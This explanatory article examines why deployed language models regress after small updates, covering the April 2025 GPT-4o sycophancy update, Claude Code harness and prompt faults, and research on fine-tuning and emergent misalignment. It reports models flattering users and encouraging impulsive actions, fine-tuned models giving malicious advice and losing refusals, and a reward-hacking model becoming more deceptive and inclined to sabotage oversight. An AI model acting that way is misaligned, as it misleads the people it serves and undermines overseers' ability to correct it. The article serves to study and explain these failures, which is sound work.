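# Why production language models can break after small updates that pass internal evaluation and red-teaming

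## What a deployed language model consists of and how updates are checked

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time, using billions of numbers (its weights) set during training. People who use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok send their messages to a deployed system, which includes the weights, standing instructions, surrounding software, safety filters and the code that runs it all on the operator's machines. Operators change these components often, mostly through small updates that they do not treat as the launch of a new model.

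Some small updates have visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing fault began sending requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers that August, affecting 0.8 percent of them at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. In both cases, the company's usual tests missed the problem, which became clear only once people were using the system. Engineers call this a regression, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. The question is how specialists whose job is to look for regressions can miss one that ordinary users notice.

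### The path of one message

When a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood pressure tablets, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of her question before the model receives it. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and forbidden subjects. Some instructions apply only under certain conditions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists such conditional instructions among the protections the company adds outside the model.

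The harness, the software around the model, determines what else the model receives. It keeps the earlier turns of the conversation, makes tools available and fixes settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the harness in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, sends a default effort level with each request and normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so the model can use it in later steps. A memory feature may add a note from last month that names the user's tablets. A retrieval step may add passages from a web search, as Google does for answers that need fresh or authoritative information.

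The assembled text, which may be many times longer than the question, goes to a router, which assigns it to a group of servers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each with its own optimisations, and in 2025 it had separate servers for ordinary and very long inputs. The server uses the model's weights to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text.

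The serving software then chooses one token. For Claude, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, discards the rest, and draws at random from those it kept. This method, called top-p sampling, is meant to keep out nonsense. If "check" had a probability of 0.90, "ask" had 0.095 and all other tokens shared the remaining 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 would leave only "check" and "ask". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the calculation starts again for the next one.

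Safety filters can act before the model receives a message or after it has written a reply. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an input filter against requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a separate measure to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Neither is part of the model's weights, so an operator can tighten, loosen or accidentally break a filter without changing the model.

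### What can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes to a deployed language model by layer. At the model layer, an operator can train the weights further, replace them with a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or store them at lower numerical precision. The layer around the model contains the system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools, routing rules and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. The outermost layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) and the substitution of one model for another mid-session. A change at any layer counts as a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the operator does not publicly tie it to a named version and date.

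A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias points to whichever version the operator currently chooses. The alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented snapshots that customers could keep using, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, but none of those seven disclosed which dated snapshot it used, so chatbot users usually cannot find out which version is answering them.

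Developers also introduce new model names quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, the last three about three weeks apart. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.6 card for its evaluation approach. Whether a change counts as a launch or an update depends partly on how it is labelled, and the label can affect how much testing the change gets.

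### Training after pretraining

A model acquires its general knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. An assistant's behaviour comes mostly from post-training, which OpenAI describes in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, until it tends to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt and reward signals score them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

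A reward signal can measure almost anything: whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals pull in different directions, so their relative weighting matters as much as their content. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

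where each r is the score from one signal and each w its weight. Suppose an accuracy signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while an approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With accuracy weighted at 1 and approval at w, the frank answer earns 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The two tie at w = 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, although both signals still score every answer exactly as they did before.

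Penalties work through the same mechanism. At xAI, a language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. The penalty is applied either in scenarios built to provoke that behaviour or across many kinds of task.

A regular ChatGPT model update in this period meant a new round of post-training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Staff often tested many minor adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated it.

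### What an update can break

The simplest kind of regression is a drop in quality, such as wrong answers, faulty code, or lost context. This can happen without any change to the weights. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Users soon reported that the product seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April.

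An update can also change a model's tone, its candour or the opinions it endorses without affecting its competence. GPT-4o's flattery is the standard example. Such a change is harder to score than a wrong answer because many of the prompts that reveal it have no single correct reply.

Weakened safety means that the system more readily produces output its operator's rules forbid. In May 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on deliberately difficult prompts and measured the share of replies that stayed within policy. Compared with the previous model, the share fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content, both statistically significant drops. An improvement elsewhere can also weaken safety. Grok 4.20 followed system prompts more faithfully than its predecessors, and xAI reports that this made it more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. When tested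 with such prompts, it had a violation rate of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for Grok 4.1.

These categories overlap. Flattery is a matter of manner, but it can also endanger a user in a mental health crisis, as OpenAI itself later noted. The classification still mattered because in early 2025 a safety problem could stop a release far more easily than a personality problem.

### The checks before release

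OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, published a week after the update that made its model more flattering, describes how a large operator reviewed a new version at the time.

The review included offline evaluations, in which staff run fixed sets of prompts through the candidate model and score the answers, without real users. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. These tests are best at detecting lower quality on tasks where an answer is right or wrong. The results informed the launch decision, but OpenAI did not describe passing the tests as a requirement for launch.

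Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. These dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. It used its evaluations of hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception more to track progress. A drop in a safety score does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant despite the drops described above, with the extra filter for erotic content and further limits on both categories for users it believed might be under 18. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that one automated safety score, for prompts with images, was 3.1 percentage points worse than the previous model's. Staff reviewed the flagged material by hand and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This is a reasonable way to handle an imperfect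 automatic grader, but it leaves the final decision to human judgement.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards against the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The company's leadership accepted or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the outcome. By August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, bars deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Under that document, the company "may" run lighter evaluations of an updated model to see whether more evaluation is needed.

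Expert spot checks, which OpenAI called "vibe checks", are much less formal. Experienced model designers talked with each new version at length and judged whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. Of all the checks, these were the most likely to reveal a change in the model's manner. In April 2025 some testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but they had no power to block it.

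Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make the system behave harmfully. At the time, OpenAI reserved it for frontier models (the most capable ones) and for models that introduced risky new product surfaces. A personality update to a model almost a year old would not obviously have qualified. Google uses specialists from outside the development team, who report their findings to it, and for child safety Google DeepMind sets thresholds that a model must meet before launch. One of Google's teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to its progress report. xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. Such testing is valuable, but it is unclear how far the findings apply to the public version. More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on requests from human red-teamers and on challenging requests from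 real use.

After the safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old one to others and compares their reactions. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of people. These measures reflect what users like in the moment, so a flattering model can do very well on them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave them more weight than the testers' unease. Trials with live users can also test for harm. During online experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reviewed replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance and saw no increase in undesirable ones.

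A canary release sends a change to a small share of traffic first, so that engineers can spot a fault and roll the change back before it reaches everyone. In 2025, Anthropic used canary groups alongside benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by its engineering teams. This works only if someone recognises the symptoms. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests produces about eight mediocre answers in a thousand, which are easy to overlook.

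Changes to the harness are checked partly by other methods, because the harness is ordinary software. For Claude Code, Anthropic used model evaluations, human and automated code review, automated tests of single functions and of the whole product, and trials by its own staff. After the failures of spring 2026, it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add "soak periods" of limited use and gradual rollouts for anything that might trade off against intelligence. Google says that a forum at Google DeepMind approves its model releases, while applications built on the models go through separate reviews.

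In May 2025 OpenAI also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It has since started replaying past conversations with the unreleased model, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a stage of internal deployment between research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks had already exposed failures that existing evaluations missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

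## How a change to training can alter behaviour outside its target

OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, but it also made the model flatter users more. Such side effects are hard to rule out because the same weights help to produce every answer a language model gives. Training that adjusts them to improve one kind of answer also shifts others, and engineers cannot work out beforehand by how much. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually edit the code that checks spelling without affecting the code that prints, but a language model has no separate part for tone, honesty or refusals.

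In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observed this shift inside open Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small dataset) on narrow material such as risky financial advice. Before and after, they recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. The activations for unrelated test questions moved in broadly the same direction as those for the training questions. The two shifts were more similar when the activations for the test and training questions already overlapped before fine-tuning.

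### How small changes in reward add up

Reinforcement learning adds a complication of its own. The earlier example showed that a large enough weight on user approval makes flattery pay. Several small increases can have the same effect, especially if the weights are shares of a fixed total, so that raising one dilutes the rest. Suppose that user approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their totals are:

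honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so the tipping point is w ≈ 0.29. Suppose w starts at zero and three teams each propose a change that adds 0.1 to it.

| Changes adopted | w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Any two | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
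| All three | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each of the three teams tests only its own change, sees the honest answer win comfortably, and has no reason to object. The flattering answer scores higher only when the changes are combined. Its margin is just 0.01, but training repeats the comparison across many responses and keeps pushing the model toward the higher-scoring answer. Real training is messier, since scores are noisy and a model's habits usually change gradually. The arithmetic still shows why passing three separate tests does not guarantee that the combined model will behave well.

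### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update was such a combination. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, it merged several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The signal was appealing because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

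OpenAI engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to use it every day.

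The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, also generally looked good. But none of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

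A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. OpenAI launched the update based on its measurements and later called that decision "the wrong call".

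The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.

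The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that still had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An operator that bundles many changes into one set of weights cannot remove the bad one and keep the others without retraining.

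OpenAI is well placed to know what went into the update, what the checks showed and when it acted, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback. The newspaper's account is simpler still: teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

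All three versions fit the arithmetic above, but none includes the experiment that would decide between them, which is to retrain the model with one ingredient left out and see how much of the flattery remains. The thumbs-up signal therefore likely contributed to the flattery, but by an unknown amount.

OpenAI agreed to let personality problems block a launch. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations. OpenAI's first statement had also offered users a choice of several default personalities.

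### The goblin habit

Training for selectable personalities later had a less serious side effect too, making ChatGPT use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

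A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in all other traffic. The personality's system prompt, which called for playful language, explained some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the versions with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

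That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its replies then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to mention them.

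OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the reward had affected its fine-tuning examples, which contained many goblins and gremlins. A search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but because of this data it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the habit.

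The evidence here is better than in the GPT-4o case, because staff compared replies to identical tasks and tracked the word "goblin" through training in both conditions. A single word is easy to count, but a person or a model would have to judge each reply in the logs to find flattery, because no keyword identifies it.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals and more errors

Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a control, a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the suspected cause. Academic experiments can include one because they are smaller.

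Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary, well-meant training data could weaken a model's refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, for a single pass on public datasets that teach a model to follow instructions. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that received a 5.

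| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after, so the prompt cannot explain the difference. Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The new training may have overwritten part of the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training to be helpful may have conflicted with the training to refuse. Settings that changed the weights more aggressively generally did more damage. The damage was also uneven, and an overall safety score could hide much of that variation. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst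 affected.

Adding safety examples to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250, 500 or 1,000 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 percent to 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 percent respectively. Even the lowest of these rates was more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

An operator that repeats its refusal tests after every update should at least notice a change of this size. Refusal tests can miss harm caused by a change in personality, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while preserving the content as far as possible, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the result. The dataset was small, with 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages,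 according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four sets of questions with checkable answers. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

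Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AdvBench (refusal of harmful requests), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.

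Of these experiments, this one most resembles the GPT-4o incident. A change meant to alter the model's manner also altered its accuracy, and people who were sad or mistaken were the most exposed to the errors.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on narrowly harmful data can affect its behaviour much more broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

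Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

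The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Others have found the effect in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 16.7 and 35 percent of their replies to eight open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 percent for versions trained on sound answers in the same fields. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model,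 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned replies from zero to 40.7 percent.

#### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. A model trained on human writing learns to imitate many characters, including villains. When fine-tuning trains it to give bad advice, strengthening a villain persona is an efficient way to produce that advice, but this also strengthens the villain's other habits. The team searched for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

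Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's replies for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, replies to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This pattern did not appear in a model prompted to play an evil character. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average.

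The two explanations conflict less than the argument suggests. Experiments that strengthen or weaken a feature show that it can cause misalignment. The distance results show that fine-tuning does not change the model's character equally on all prompts, so the persona account is at best incomplete. The language model that scored the replies agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.6), so the exact figures are less certain than the trend. The trend is useful to testers because it implies that a fixed set of prompts far from the new training data will tend to understate the harm.

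A safety suite made up of harmful requests is likely to miss emergent misalignment, which mostly shows up as harmful answers to innocent questions, while the answers to harmful questions stay much the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also tested a misaligned model on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal of misalignment.

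#### How much it takes, and whether it lasts

A few bad examples in a large dataset did not produce visible misalignment in these experiments. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment once 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 percent of the code. But the toxic-persona feature became substantially more active when 5 percent of the data was bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still zero. These thresholds apply to accidental contamination. In earlier research, data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

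Repairing the misalignment looked easy at first, because about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 percent in the insecure-code model, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues initially saw an equally rapid recovery in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further bad training could misalign the model again. Their experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, and it does not overturn the GPT-4o result, but it suggests that operators should check whether a quick repair has changed more than the style of the answers.

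It is also unclear whether text written by people can have this effect. Vetter and colleagues did not reliably produce misalignment when they fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination, but they did when they used question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same material. Zhang and colleagues, however, found broad misalignment after training models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers did more harm, but even the highest-voted ones had this effect. The question-and-answer form may matter more than who wrote the text. If so, operators have reason to be careful, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same form.

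### How closely the experiments resemble production updates

These experiments use the same basic methods as commercial post-training, and some use the same models, but their datasets are much less realistic. To get a clear effect, a researcher may fill a dataset entirely with bad answers on one subject and leave out the safety examples. A commercial update mixes many kinds of data and reward, including some meant to protect safety, and the operator then tests the result. An effect size such as the 40.7 percent above is therefore a poor predictor of what a routine update would do. The warmth study is more realistic, because its training data contained no deliberate errors and a company might plausibly want the change it made. But it used rewritten examples, whereas the suspected cause of GPT-4o's flattery was a reward based on users' ratings.

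The experiments may understate the risk of production updates. Most of them change one thing at a time, which makes their conclusions clear but provides little evidence about how changes interact. OpenAI suspected that GPT-4o went wrong because of several changes acting together.

Wang and colleagues call their synthetic datasets artificial, but say similar failures could arise in practice from careless data cleaning, deliberate poisoning, or graders that give high scores to incorrect solutions. In an early test of the third cause, they trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The resulting model scored 0 percent on their main test for misalignment, but it was more deceptive, invented more facts and was more inclined to sabotage oversight.

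## How a change to instructions or surrounding software can break a model

An operator can break a deployed system without retraining anything, because the probability of each token depends on the text as well as the weights:

P(next token | system prompt, history, new message, reply so far; weights).

Editing anything before the semicolon changes these probabilities, even though the weights stay the same. The effect builds up as the reply grows. For example, an instruction to be brief may make the model less likely to open with a plan. If it skips the plan, it generates the rest of the reply without one to draw on.

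One line in a system prompt applies to every conversation and takes precedence over what the user types. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) give the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted material, so the model should refuse when a user asks for a picture of Mario. They add that operators can rewrite a prompt almost instantly and that developers rarely report systematic tests of their prompts. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares 17 models under 20 prompts. The models whose internal activations changed most deeply also varied most in what they wrote (a rank correlation of 0.76). An operator therefore cannot assume that an instruction harmless with one model will be harmless with its successor.

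### Claude Code in spring 2026

Between early March and 20 April 2026, many users of Claude Code found that it had become worse at programming. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and the system prompt. The API was unaffected, so anyone who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

#### Lower default effort

The first change, the lower default reasoning effort, was a deliberate trade-off. When Claude Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, the default was high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. On 4 March the company changed the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product.

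The tests did detect a loss here, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. When users complained, the company added startup notices and a selector to make the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April, after more customers said they would rather have high effort by default and lower it for simple tasks, Anthropic reversed the change.

#### Deleted reasoning

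The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code keeps recently processed text in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and Claude Code must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour could use up a significant part of their allowance on one message.

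On 26 March, Anthropic released a change intended to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning from the current turn.

Suppose that Claude is renaming a function throughout a program and leaves one file alone because an outside customer depends on the old name. When the programmer comes back from lunch, the history still contains the edits, but the reason for the exception has been deleted, so Claude may "correct" the remaining file. Real users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change was meant to save users money, but the repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why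 some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

The faulty code passed Anthropic's usual code reviews, automated tests and staff trials. It caused trouble only in stale sessions, which a tester would have to set up on purpose. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Staff later ran the company's code-review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the error when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

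The damage from lost reasoning varies greatly with the task. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) ran its M2 model with and without the reasoning from earlier turns:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

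A team that checked only the software benchmark would have seen a loss of about 2 points and might have dismissed it as noise. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also reports a modest effect, about 2 to 5 percent, for Qwen models on tasks requiring several rounds of tool use.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the variation. When an intermediate conclusion existed only in an agent's reasoning, the agent later had to work it out again, reason further or make a new plan in 67.3 percent of cases. When the agent had already written the conclusion into code, a file or a tool's output, the figure was 36.2 percent. A programming agent writes down much of its thinking as code, which may be why the software score fell least. In one controlled test, keeping only the latest block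 of reasoning preserved the score, while deleting that block as well lowered it. A method that removed the most predictable reasoning raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.718 and cut input tokens by a quarter. Anthropic's idea of trimming old reasoning was therefore reasonable, but its code trimmed far more than intended.

#### Word limits

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and the instruction went live with the new model on 16 April.

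While investigating the complaints, Anthropic staff removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which a modest test set could easily miss. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The drop probably occurred because a model does some of its reasoning in the text it writes, so limiting the length of that text also limits its reasoning. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern in task-oriented conversations, where instructions that shortened replies appeared to harm reasoning. Anthropic also found that the word limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

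#### Three faults that looked like one

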